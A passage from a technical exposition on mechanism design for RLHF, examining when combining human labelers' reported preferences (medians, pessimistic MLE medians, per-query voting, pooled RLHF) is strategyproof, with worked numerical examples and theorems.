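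The median is (1, 0.5), and nobody can improve on it by lying. Labeler 1 already has their favorite policy. Labeler 2 would like less of the second feature, but the other two both report 0.5 for it, so the median is 0.5 whatever labeler 2 reports. Labeler 3 would like less of the first feature, but the other two both report 1, so labeler 3 can't change that median either. Labeler 1 had to lie to get this policy under the sum, but the median selects it when everyone reports honestly. Labeler 3 is worse off as a result, because the median ignores how much they care.

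As with medians of ideal weights, groups can still gain by lying together when there are three or more features. If three labelers have parameters (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3) on the box [−1, 1]³, each gets a reward of −1 when all report honestly, but 1 when all report (1, 1, 1).

### Features that compete

The median stops being strategyproof when more of one feature means less of another. Suppose there are three actions, each with its own feature, and three labelers with the following parameters.

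| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median, labeler 1 reports (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

If all labelers report honestly, the trained policy picks action 2, which is worth 0.8 to labeler 1. If labeler 1 claims that action 2 is worthless, the policy picks action 1, which is worth 1 to them.

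The achievable occupancies form a triangle because the probabilities of the three actions must sum to one. Labeler 1 likes action 2, but can raise the chance of action 1 by lowering action 2's median. If the occupancies formed a box, a lie about the second feature could affect only that feature. A better rule for the triangle wouldn't solve the problem, because Hylland's theorem leaves only random dictatorships.

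Labelers can have a large incentive to lie even when the response features deviate only slightly from a box. Suppose that the four responses to a prompt have features (0.9, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so one corner is at (0.9, 1) instead of (1, 1). The labelers' parameters are (0.8, 1), (0.1, 0.02) and (1, −1). The median is (0.8, 0.02), which gives the response (0.9, 1) a score of 0.74 and the response (1, −1) a score of 0.78. Training therefore picks (1, −1), which is worth −0.2 to labeler 1.

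If labeler 1 instead reports (0.1, 1), the median becomes (0.1, 0.02). The two responses now score 0.11 and 0.08, so training picks (0.9, 1), which is worth 1.72 to labeler 1. The lie works because the median for the second feature is so small that a slight loss in the first feature outweighs it. Making the dent smaller doesn't solve this, because another profile with an even smaller median would have the same problem.

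The designer can largely repair the rule by replacing each median with its sign, +1 or −1, before training. In the example, both medians are positive, so training uses (1, 1) and picks (0.9, 1) from honest reports. Because the weights are equal in size, training won't sacrifice a whole feature to avoid a small loss on another. A labeler can then gain at most 0.1 times their weight on the first feature by lying. A designer who relies on this result should therefore use the signs rather than the raw medians.

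### Limits on drift

Training usually keeps the model close to the original, and this changes the shape of the achievable set. Suppose the designer picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose KL divergence from the original model is within a fixed budget. If two different policies are within the budget, an even mixture of them has a divergence strictly below it, so the designer can still adjust the mixture to move the features in any direction. The achievable set is therefore strictly convex, meaning that its boundary contains no straight segments. This holds as long as the budget is too small to eliminate any response completely.

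Restricting labelers to linear preferences does not avoid dictatorship on a strictly convex set. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, consider deterministic rules that always pick a point on the boundary of such a set, for labelers who may have any linear preference over two or more features. They prove that every such rule that is strategyproof and unanimous is a dictatorship. Training on a single reward parameter within a drift budget always leads to the boundary. So if labelers don't care about drift for its own sake, every strategyproof and unanimous method of combining their parameters into one is a dictatorship.

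Under the median, a labeler can gain by misreporting. Suppose the achievable set is a disc of radius 1, so that training on a parameter moves the model one unit in that parameter's direction. Three labelers have the parameters (1, 0), (4, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The median is (1, 0.5), and the resulting policy is worth 0.89 to labeler 1. If labeler 1 instead reports (4, 0), the median becomes (4, 0.5) and the policy is worth 0.99 to them. Rescaling all reports to the same length would rule out this lie, but the theorem implies that other profitable lies would remain.

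The proof uses the menu of outcomes that one of two labelers can reach while the other's report stays fixed. Together, the two labelers' incentives imply that adding some convex set to the convex hull of this menu gives the whole achievable set. If all the outcomes lie on a strictly convex boundary, the menu must contain either a single outcome, in which case the labeler has no influence, or every outcome, in which case the labeler is a dictator.

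Chen and Wang also show that the impossibility disappears if the outcome can lie inside the set. The designer can train a separate policy for each labeler and average the policies, for instance by answering each prompt with a randomly chosen labeler's policy. A labeler's report then affects only their own policy, so they have no reason to misreport. But the average doesn't use the whole drift budget. On the disc, two labelers with parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get a reward of 0.5 from the average, while the best compromise on the boundary would give each 0.71.

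If the designer draws one policy at random and deploys it for everyone, labelers may also care about the risk. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere*, require honesty to be best for every labeler who is risk-averse or risk-neutral. The sphere is a reasonable approximation for a small drift budget, after the designer rescales the features. A unanimous rule that meets this requirement must be a random dictatorship when there are two features, but rules based on small committees also qualify when there are four or more.

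Suppose three labelers' favorite directions lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. A random dictatorship gives each a utility of 1 with probability 1/3 and −0.5 otherwise. The committee rule moves the policy in a random direction that none of the three cares about, so each gets 0 for certain, which is also the average under random dictatorship. But few designers would want a model to change at random in ways nobody asked for.

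### Learning the weights from comparisons

So far, labelers have reported their parameters directly. In practice, a program has to estimate each labeler's parameter from m noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the parameter that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm has five steps.

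1. For each labeler i, compute the estimate $\hat\theta_i$ from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Build a confidence set $C_i$ of the parameters that fit labeler i's data well enough.
3. Take one parameter from each confidence set and compute their coordinate-wise median. The set $\mathscr{C}$ contains every median that can arise in this way.
4. Score each policy π by its value under the least favorable of these medians, $\min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle$.
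5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The confidence set in step 2 is an ellipsoid around the estimate. Let $x_{ij}$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in labeler i's j-th query. Then

$$C_i=\Bigl\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma_i}\le f\Bigr\},\qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_i}^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\langle v,x_{ij}\rangle^2=v^\top\Sigma_i v.$$

The norm measures how much the reward gaps in the labeler's own queries differ, on average, between two parameters. If a feature rarely varied in those queries, parameters with very different weights on it all fit the data, so the ellipsoid is long in that direction.

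The radius f is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(N/\delta))/m}$, which is large enough for the ellipsoids to contain all the labelers' true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the underlying error bound from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023).

In the same work, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao justify the pessimism in step 4 with a four-response problem in which the data contain only one comparison between responses 2 and 3. If that comparison comes out wrong by chance, the plain estimate leads to a policy that picks response 1 or 2 when response 4 is best. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times labelers compare responses 1 and 2. The pessimistic version heavily discounts a response whose advantage depends on one comparison, and its error goes to zero as the data grow.

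On a box, if we treat each feature separately, the pessimistic algorithm sets a feature to its maximum when all its possible medians are positive and to its minimum when all are negative. When the possible medians include both signs, any nonzero value could lower the policy's reward, so the algorithm sets the feature as close to zero as possible.

This makes the zero point of each feature matter, even though comparisons depend only on differences between responses. If politeness runs from 1 to 5, the algorithm makes the model as rude as possible whenever the labelers' preferences are uncertain. A designer can avoid this by measuring every feature relative to the original model, so that uncertain features stay at their original levels.

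### What a labeler can still gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what labeler i can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}{m}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where c is a constant. Ignoring logarithms, this is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/m}$, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

A small incentive to misreport remains because an estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose two labelers have clear and opposite views on a feature, so labeler 3 decides the vote. Labeler 3's weight is 0.15, and each of their 100 comparisons varies only this feature, by 1. If labeler 3 answers honestly, they pick the response with more of the feature only about 54% of the time, and the estimate of their weight is negative with a probability of about 23%. If the designer trains on the plain median of the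 estimates, a negative estimate moves the feature to −1 instead of 1, which lowers the policy's value to labeler 3 by 0.3. The expected loss is about 0.07.

Labeler 3 can avoid nearly all of this loss by answering like someone with a weight of 2. A weight of 0.15 is close to the worst case, because a much smaller weight would matter less to the labeler and a much larger one would be easy to detect. With 10,000 comparisons, the most a labeler can gain this way is about 0.007.

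This lie exaggerates a preference the labeler has. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that reversing the sign of a preference can only hurt a labeler, so labelers are tempted only to exaggerate, which protects the sign against estimation error.

The factor κ_i measures how well labeler i's queries cover the possible policies. It is the largest error in any policy's value that can result from an error of size 1 on the queries. Suppose two features range over the box [−1, 1]². In 98% of labeler i's queries, one response is 1 higher than the other on both features. In the remaining 2%, one response is 1 higher on the first feature and 1 lower on the second. These queries measure the sum of the two weights well but their difference badly.

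| Policy's feature occupancy | $\Vert z_\pi\Vert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 1.01 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 7.07 |

So κ_i is 7.07, even if (1, 1) is the best policy for the group. If a designer wants only a good policy, data that covers the best one is usually enough. Strategyproofness needs more coverage, because honesty has to be a good choice whatever the other labelers report. Their reports may lead to (1, −1), and labeler i's value for that policy depends on the difference that the queries barely tested. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if honesty only has to be nearly best when everyone else is honest, the queries need to cover only the policy that honest reports produce.

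κ_i depends on the queries and not on the answers, so labelers can't influence it, but the designer can by choosing queries that vary the features separately. If half of the queries were of each kind, κ_i would be 1.41, and the same bound would hold with a twenty-fifth as many comparisons.

The constant c can be large because it contains the factor $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$, where B is the maximum length of a parameter and L that of a feature vector. When reward gaps are large, labelers choose almost deterministically, so their choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap. With 100 labelers, 1,000 comparisons each, ten features between −1 and 1, parameters of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius of the confidence sets is 3.4 if the rest of the constant is 1. The error allowed on a typical query is then larger than the length of any labeler's parameter. The bound shows how the incentive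 shrinks with more data, but it gives no useful guarantee at this scale.

### Where the proof needs separate intervals

The proof compares labeler i's outcome from answering honestly with a benchmark, the outcome they would get if the algorithm used their true parameter and estimated only the other labelers' parameters. The first step is an argument that no lie can beat this benchmark. The second step shows that honest answers fall short of it by at most κ_i times the estimation error in labeler i's own parameter.

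The argument that no lie beats the benchmark treats each feature separately. That is correct if the confidence sets are also boxes, but in an ellipsoid the range of plausible values for one feature's parameter can depend on the other's value. Suppose labelers 1 and 3 have parameters (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both estimated very precisely. Labeler 2's estimate is (0.5, −0.005) with a confidence radius of 0.01, and their queries are the lopsided ones described above.

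If labeler 1 is honest, both medians come from labeler 2. The data leave the difference between labeler 2's weights uncertain, and a policy that raises both features together is safe from this uncertainty. The algorithm therefore picks approximately (1, 0.92), even though labeler 2's estimated weight on the second feature is slightly negative. This policy is worth only 0.08 to labeler 1.

Now suppose labeler 1 answers like someone with parameter (0.2, −1). The median for the first feature then comes from labeler 1, while the median for the second still comes from labeler 2. Raising both features together no longer protects against anything, so the algorithm leaves the second feature at 0. The resulting policy, (1, 0), is worth 1 to labeler 1, who therefore gains 0.92 by lying.

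More data don't remove this gain if labeler 2's weight on the second feature shrinks in proportion to the radius. The bound therefore can't hold for every possible set of reports when the confidence sets are tilted ellipsoids. It fails only when the labeler who decides a feature is almost indifferent to it, so failures may be rare in practice.

A designer can fix the problem by replacing each ellipsoid with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it, which gives each weight its own confidence interval. Each feature's outcome then depends only on the intervals for that feature, and no labeler can beat the benchmark by lying. An honest labeler falls short of the benchmark only on features where their own interval includes zero, and there their true weight is at most the width of the interval. Adding up these losses on the box [−1, 1]^d shows that lying gains a labeler at most $2\sqrt d\,\kappa_i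 f$. Using boxes makes the bound larger by a factor of order √d, but the bound holds whatever the other labelers report.

### Decisions with several steps

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to models that act over several steps, such as an agent that searches for information before it answers. Labelers compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and the program adds up the features over each trajectory's steps. A policy's feature occupancy is now averaged over the situations that the policy itself leads to. If the achievable occupancies fill a box, the incentive bound has the same form as before.

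The box is harder to justify here because an early action can limit what is possible later. For example, an agent that spends most of its time searching may be unable to finish quickly.

The constant also grows very fast with the number of steps. With H steps, it contains the factor $2+e^{HLB}+e^{-HLB}$. If LB is 1, this factor is about 5 for one step and about 22,000 for ten. Averaging the features over a trajectory instead of adding them would keep the factor from growing, but would assume that labelers' choices become no more consistent when trajectories differ at every step. A designer could test this assumption on real labelers with repeated comparisons.

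## Voting separately on each query

The box assumption fails when features overlap, as most useful features do. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this assumption by having labelers vote on the model's decisions instead of its features. They assume instead that the model has exactly two possible responses to each query and that the designer knows how often each query comes up in use.

### The impact of a model

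For a query z, let $\alpha_z$ be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. A labeler with parameter $\theta_i$ gains $\langle\theta_i,\alpha_z\rangle$ when the model gives the first response instead of the second. A model with parameter $\theta$ gives the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)$, where $\sigma(x)=e^x/(1+e^x)$ as in the Bradley–Terry model. Its impact is the vector

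$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\alpha_z\bigl(\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr],$$

averaged over the queries in use. This is the model's feature occupancy minus that of a model that tosses a coin on every query.

If we measure a labeler's welfare as the gain over that coin-tossing model, it is

$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\langle\theta_i,\alpha_z\rangle\bigl(\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr]=\langle\theta_i,\psi(\theta)\rangle,$$

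because $\theta_i$ is the same on every query and comes out of the average. Welfare depends on the model's parameter in a complicated way but is linear in its impact.

Suppose every request offers a choice between two of three styles: a short answer (A), a long answer (B) or a question back to the user (C). The three pairs are equally common, and each style has its own feature. Each entry of the impact vector is then the share of requests in which the model uses that style, minus the share expected if a coin flip decided each choice. A model that always chooses A over B or C, and B over C, uses A in two thirds of requests, B in one third and C in none. Coin flips would produce each style a third of the time, so the impact is (1/3, 0, −1/3). A labeler who values the styles at 1, 0.1 and 0 therefore gains 1/3 from this model over coin flips.

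### Why the achievable impacts form a zonotope

Each query contributes $\alpha_z$ times $\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)-\tfrac12$ to the impact. This multiplier is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the contribution lies on a line segment centered on zero. If we could set the multipliers independently, the possible impacts would be the sum of these segments, which is a zonotope. In the example, the zonotope is a hexagon, and its six corners are the impacts of the six rankings of the styles.

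A single parameter can't set the multipliers independently, because the reward gap between A and C is always the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. So no parameter makes the model prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But a model with those preferences would use each style a third of the time, so its impact would be zero, the same as the coin's. More generally, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact in the interior of the zonotope comes from exactly one parameter in the span of the queries, which is the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding the $\alpha_z$.

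To see that there is at most one, suppose $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have the same impact, and write $g_z$ and $g'_z$ for the reward gaps that they give on query z. Then

$$0=\langle\theta-\theta',\,\psi(\theta)-\psi(\theta')\rangle=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[(g_z-g'_z)(\sigma(g_z)-\sigma(g'_z))\bigr].$$

Since $\sigma$ is increasing, every term is positive unless the two gaps are equal. The parameters therefore agree on every query, and two vectors in the span that agree on every query are identical. Outside the span, vectors can differ without changing any choice, such as by adding 5 to the scores of all three styles.

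To see that there is at least one, take a target impact $p$ in the interior and consider the function

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\log(1+e^{g_z})-\tfrac12 g_z\bigr]-\langle p,\theta\rangle.$$

The gradient of F is $\psi(\theta)-p$. Far from the origin in any direction $u$ within the span, F grows at the rate $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z|\langle u,\alpha_z\rangle|-\langle p,u\rangle$. The first term is the largest value of $\langle u,\cdot\rangle$ on the zonotope, and $p$ is in the interior, so the rate is positive. F therefore eventually rises in every direction, so it has a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the impact $\psi(\theta)$ equals $p$.

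A designer can only approach impacts on the boundary, because they require the model to be certain on some queries, which takes infinitely large reward gaps. If the model's parameter is ν times labeler i's own, the labeler loses at most a fraction $2e^{-\nu m_i}$ of their best possible welfare, where $m_i$ is their smallest nonzero reward gap on any query. If $m_i$ is 0.1, setting ν to 53 keeps the loss below 1%.

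The box of feature occupancies is the special case where any two queries are either parallel or orthogonal. Parallel segments add up to a longer segment, and orthogonal segments add up to a box. When the sides of the box are parallel to the feature axes, a labeler's vote on a query depends only on the sign of their weight on one feature. A majority vote on each query then gives the same model as a majority vote on each feature.

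### A vote on every query

Let $s_{z,i}$ be labeler i's vote on query z, which is +1 if they prefer the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. Nobody can vote on every future query, so labelers report their parameters and a program computes the votes from them. For each query, the designer chooses a function $f_z$ that turns the N votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the model gives the first response with probability $(1+f_z)/2$. The function must not decrease when a vote changes from −1 to +1, and it must equal 1 when all votes are +1 and −1 when all are −1.

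Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof and unanimous. Labeler i's welfare is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,\langle\theta_i,\alpha_z\rangle\bigr].$$

If labeler i prefers the first response to a query, their best vote is +1, because they want $f_z$ to be as large as possible and it never falls as their vote rises. If they prefer the second response, their best vote is −1 for the same reason. Their vote on one query doesn't affect any other, so by reporting honestly they cast the best vote on every query. If all labelers have the same parameter, every vote is unanimous and the model makes every decision as they would.

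The designer has a lot of freedom in choosing the functions. The function for one query might use a simple majority, while the function for another selects a risky response only if three quarters of the labelers prefer it. The designer must choose the functions before seeing any reports.

Voting on queries also avoids a difficulty with voting on features. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) characterized the strategyproof rules for generalized single-peaked preferences when the available outcomes don't form a box. Voters still vote on each coordinate separately, but the rules must satisfy the intersection property, which ensures that the chosen coordinates together form an available outcome. Query votes need no such condition, because the answer to one query never limits the answer to another.

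The answers may still not fit any single ranking. Suppose three labelers rank the styles A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of two to one choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Since this cycle has zero impact, the designer can replace it with a model that scores all styles equally without changing any labeler's welfare.

### Menus and the missing list

The menu test for a single reward weight also applies to impacts. Following Barberà and Peleg, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each labeler gets the impact they like best from a menu, or option set, that depends only on the other labelers' reports.

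Suppose three labelers decide each query by majority vote. Labeler 2 ranks the styles A > B > C, and labeler 3 ranks them B > A > C. Labelers 2 and 3 disagree only about A and B, so labeler 1's menu has two rankings, A > B > C and B > A > C.

The menu description makes it easy to check a given rule but not to find out which rules exist. Finding them is hard because the same impact must be the favorite item on every labeler's menu, and each labeler's menu changes with the others' reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues, citing Barberà's survey *Strategy-proof social choice*, describe listing all such rules explicitly as a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Hylland's theorem settles the lottery case only for unanimous rules.

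In the 2005 working paper on their proof of Hylland's theorem, Dutta, Peters and Sen explain why preference strengths make the problem hard. If a strategyproof rule uses only rankings, a voter who swaps two neighboring outcomes can change only the probabilities of those two. If the rule also uses strengths, changing the value of one outcome could shift every probability.

*Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2014) proves that a strategyproof voting rule meeting a mild continuity condition can use only how people rank the outcomes, even on restricted domains. This narrows the set of candidate rules, but many remain, because a ranking of whole policies contains more information than a vote on each query. For example, it shows which of two queries a labeler would rather win.

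The three styles provide an example of a strategyproof, unanimous rule that doesn't settle each query by its own vote. Labeler 1 names the best style, labeler 2 names the worst, and the model ranks the remaining style in the middle. If both name the same style, the model tosses a coin on every request. Labeler i's gain over the coin-tossing model is always

$$\tfrac13\bigl(\text{value of the style named best}-\text{value of the style named worst}\bigr).$$

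Each labeler controls only one of the two terms, so both do best by reporting honestly. If they have the same ranking, the model adopts it.

This isn't query voting, because the model's ranking of B and C can change even when the votes on that pair stay the same. Suppose labeler 1 prefers C to B and labeler 2 prefers B to C. If both like A best, labeler 2 names C as the worst style and the model ranks B above C. If both like A least, labeler 1 names C as the best style and the model ranks C above B. The hexagon is the sum of two triangles, and each labeler picks a corner of one. The full list of rules for linear preferences is therefore longer than the one Wojtowicz and colleagues describe.

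### Why linear preferences allow more rules

The theorems that rule out everything except random dictatorships apply only to richer domains. One is the unrestricted domain. Wojtowicz and colleagues name another, in which the outcomes form a convex set and people may hold any strictly convex preference with a single best point.

In these domains, the best answer to one query can depend on how the model answers another. Suppose three labelers decide two queries by majority vote. Labeler 1 most prefers the first response on both queries, then the second response on both, and ranks any mixture last. The other two labelers disagree on query 1 and both vote for the second response on query 2. If labeler 1 votes honestly, the result is a mixture. If labeler 1 votes for the second response on query 1 instead, the second response wins both queries, which is labeler 1's second choice.

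A linear preference rules this out because it adds up a separate value for each query. In the three-style example, it also allows only 12 of the 720 conceivable tie-free rankings of the hexagon's six corners, even though labelers may value the three styles in any way they like.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

If $f_z$ is the average of the votes, weighted by fixed probabilities $\lambda_i$, the model has probability $\lambda_i$ of answering each query as labeler $i$ would. This gives the same expected impact, and therefore the same welfare, as drawing one labeler at the start and deploying their ideal model, so a random dictatorship is a query-voting rule.

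A literal implementation would need a separate model for each labeler. But the expected impact lies in the zonotope, and if it is in the interior, exactly one parameter in the span of the queries produces it. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this compiling the random dictatorship into a single model. If the impact is on the boundary, a single model can approximate it as closely as the designer likes.

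The compiled model gives every labeler the same welfare as the lottery, but it doesn't answer each query as the lottery does. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 rank the styles A > B > C, labeler 3 ranks them B > C > A, and each is equally likely to be drawn. The compiled model scores A and B equally and C 1.61 lower.

| Query | Random dictatorship | Compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 67% of the time | A 50% of the time |
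| A against C | A 67% of the time | A 83% of the time |
| B against C | B 100% of the time | B 83% of the time |

The compiled model chooses C over B one time in six, although nobody prefers C to B. It offsets this by choosing A over C more often than the lottery does. A designer who cares about particular queries as well as average welfare may find this unacceptable.

A random dictatorship also loses between 16% and 42% of the best possible welfare in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined.

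### When pooled RLHF is strategyproof

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameter that ordinary RLHF fits to the pooled labels, and let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query z that favor the first response. At the best fit, no small change in the parameter improves the likelihood, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[(\mu_z-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,\alpha_z\rangle))\,\alpha_z\bigr]=0.$$

If the training queries have the same distribution as the queries in use, it follows that

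$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\bigr].$$

The model thus has the same impact as one that answers each query by copying a randomly chosen label. It usually can't match $\mu_z$ on every query, but its errors cancel in the average.

If labelers always choose the response they prefer, $\mu_z$ is the share of votes for the first response. Pooled RLHF is then a query-voting rule, so it is strategyproof and unanimous. If each labeler's share of the labels is the same on every query, the rule is a random dictatorship. If different people label different queries, the voting weights vary from query to query, but the rule is still strategyproof as long as the weights don't depend on anyone's labels. This condition fails if a platform uses people's past judgments to decide what they label next, as in the experiment by Liu, Guo and Conitzer.

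With noisy labels, $\mu_z$ also depends on how strong the labelers' preferences appear to be. Suppose three labelers each label one query many times, and their preference strengths are 1, −1 and −1, where strength is the first response's reward minus the second's.

| How the labelers answer | Share of labels for the first response |
|---|---|
| All honestly, with Bradley–Terry noise | 0.423 |
| Labeler 1 as if their strength were 5 | 0.510 |
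| All as if their strengths were five times as large | 0.336 |
| All without noise | 0.333 |

In the first row, the labelers choose the first response with probabilities 0.731, 0.269 and 0.269, which average 0.423. If labeler 1 answers as if their strength were 5, their probability rises to 0.993 and the average to 0.510, and their welfare rises from −0.077 to 0.010. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that greater exaggeration always helps, so no finite report is optimal.

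The incentive for any one person is small. With N labelers who supply equal shares of the labels, the formula for the impact implies that labeler i can gain at most

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{|g_z|}{1+e^{|g_z|}}\right]\le\frac{0.28}{N},$$

where $g_z$ is their true reward gap on query z. The gain is small when $|g_z|$ is close to zero because the labeler hardly cares, and when it is large because honest labels are already consistent. With a thousand labelers, nobody can gain more than 0.0003. But the combined effect doesn't shrink with N. If everyone exaggerates, the share of labels in the example falls from 0.423 to about 0.336, however many people hold each view.

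Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the gap between the noisy and noiseless cases. Let η multiply all preference strengths, so that a higher η means less noise. Let $\psi_i^\star$ be labeler i's ideal impact and $m_i$ their smallest reward gap on any query when η = 1. Then

$$\Bigl\|\psi(\hat\theta)-\sum_i\lambda_i\psi_i^\star\Bigr\|\le\mathbb{E}_z\|\alpha_z\|\,\sum_i\lambda_i e^{-\eta m_i}.$$

For the single query above, the bound is 0.37 when η = 1 and 0.007 when η = 5, while the actual gaps are 0.090 and 0.002. With many queries, the bound can be very loose, because even one rare query on which labelers are nearly indifferent makes $m_i$ tiny.

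These results are compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that RLHF is manipulable. The two methods they examined estimate how strong each labeler's preferences are and use those estimates to choose a policy. In pooled RLHF, noiseless labels contain no information about these strengths, but with noisy labels it can be manipulated too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie by the parameter a labeler imitates, because defining it as changes to individual labels would blur the line between manipulating the data and correcting noise. Under their definition, a labeler who always picks the response they prefer is exaggerating, even though each label is accurate, because Bradley–Terry noise would sometimes make them pick the other response. If labelers can answer this consistently, the incentive to exaggerate pushes pooled RLHF towards its strategyproof limit. If the noise is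 real hesitation that only some people can suppress, those people get more influence.

### What else the result assumes

The training queries have to match the queries the model faces in use. Suppose the training queries compare a brief reply with a plain one, and a brief and polite reply with a plain one, but in use the model only chooses between polite and plain replies. If three of five labelers pick the brief reply and four of five pick the brief and polite one, the fitted odds for politeness are 4 divided by 1.5, so the model is polite 73% of the time. If a labeler who likes both features falsely votes for the plain reply over the brief one, the odds for brevity fall to 2/3, the odds for politeness rise to 6, and the model is polite 86% of the time.

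The model must also give each response with its fitted probability. If the original model gives both responses equally often, this requires a drift penalty with a weight of 1. A smaller weight makes the model favor the higher-scoring response more strongly, and labelers can then gain by lying even when labels are noiseless.

This example uses the three labelers from the compiled model. Labeler 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and considers claiming to prefer C to B.

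| How the model uses the fitted reward | Labeler 1's expected value if honest | If lying |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two styles, penalty weight 1 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| Chooses between two styles, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.697 |
| Chooses among all three styles, penalty weight 1 | 0.500 | 0.527 |

Honest labels give A and B the same score, because B wins all its comparisons with C. The lie lowers B's score and puts A ahead. In the first row, the model then picks A over B only 61% of the time, and labeler 1 loses more from the extra appearances of C than it gains from A's lead over B. In the second row, the model picks A over B 99% of the time, so labeler 1 benefits from lying. Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by the Borda count, and ranking a strong rival below its honest position is a well-known way to manipulate that rule.

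A designer who relies on pooled RLHF being strategyproof therefore has to check the drift penalty as well as the labels. Query voting avoids this problem if the designer calculates the impact the votes imply and deploys the matching parameter.

### More than two responses

Some systems make two-way choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, one of the cases that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, but a language model usually has many possible responses to a prompt. In the last row of the table, the model chooses among all three styles at once, and a voter can gain by lying even with a penalty weight of 1.

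No other way of combining the reports would solve this without giving something up. If a single prompt has three responses with independent features, the achievable occupancies form a triangle instead of a hexagon, and by Hylland's theorem the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are random dictatorships. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not state this result, which is inferred from Hylland's theorem, but it shows how much their larger family of rules depends on two-way choices. The labelers and their values for the styles are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the model chooses from a pair of responses or from all three.

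Restricting how strongly labelers feel can bring other rules back. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies a rule that picks a response if more than half of the labelers rank it first, and otherwise draws at random from all the responses that anyone ranks first. With three responses, the temptation is to give a second choice a majority by claiming to like it best. This exchanges an even chance of all three responses for the second choice with certainty. If the responses are worth $u_1\ge u_2\ge u_3$ to the labeler, the lie doesn't pay when

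$$\frac{u_1+u_2+u_3}{3}\ge u_2,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad u_1-u_2\ge u_2-u_3.$$

Labeler 1, with values of 1, 0.1 and 0, easily meets this condition.

The condition becomes much stricter as the number of responses grows. With ten responses, if all but a labeler's top two are worthless to them, the favorite must be worth at least nine times as much as the second choice. Lederer also proves a limit on strategyproof rules that never pick a response if there is another that everyone prefers. If labelers may be almost indifferent between their top two responses, such a rule can't guarantee any response a probability much higher than the share of labelers who rank it first. Designers of language models should expect nearly indifferent labelers, because different phrasings of the same good answer are often almost equally attractive.

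## Labelers who care about the scores of particular responses

Some labelers care mainly about how the reward model scores one particular response. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes a search company that hires people to score web pages for a query and trains a ranking function on their scores. A labeler who runs a shop may care only about the score of the shop's page.

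Suppose each labeler scores one response. Labeler i's response has features $x_i$, which everyone knows, and the labeler reports a score $y_i$. A program fits a function $f$ to all the reported scores, and labeler i wants $f(x_i)$ to be as close as possible to their true score.

### One fitted value for each labeler

This is a strong restriction on preferences. The fitted function may have many parameters, but a labeler is indifferent between any two functions that give the same value to the response they care about. Their preferences over that value are single-peaked.

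A labeler's preferences over the weights may still not be separable. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a labeler who scores a response with features (1, 1) at 0 wants the two weights to sum to 0, so the best value of one weight depends on the other. But the designer knows from the features which combination of weights each labeler cares about, and a fitting rule can use that.

Take a reward with one feature, so that $f(x)=bx$ is a line through the origin. Three labelers score responses with features 1, 2 and 2, and their true scores are 1, 1 and 4. The program has to choose the slope $b$. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, which gives

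$$b=\frac{1\cdot1+2\cdot1+2\cdot4}{1^2+2^2+2^2}=\frac{11}{9}.$$

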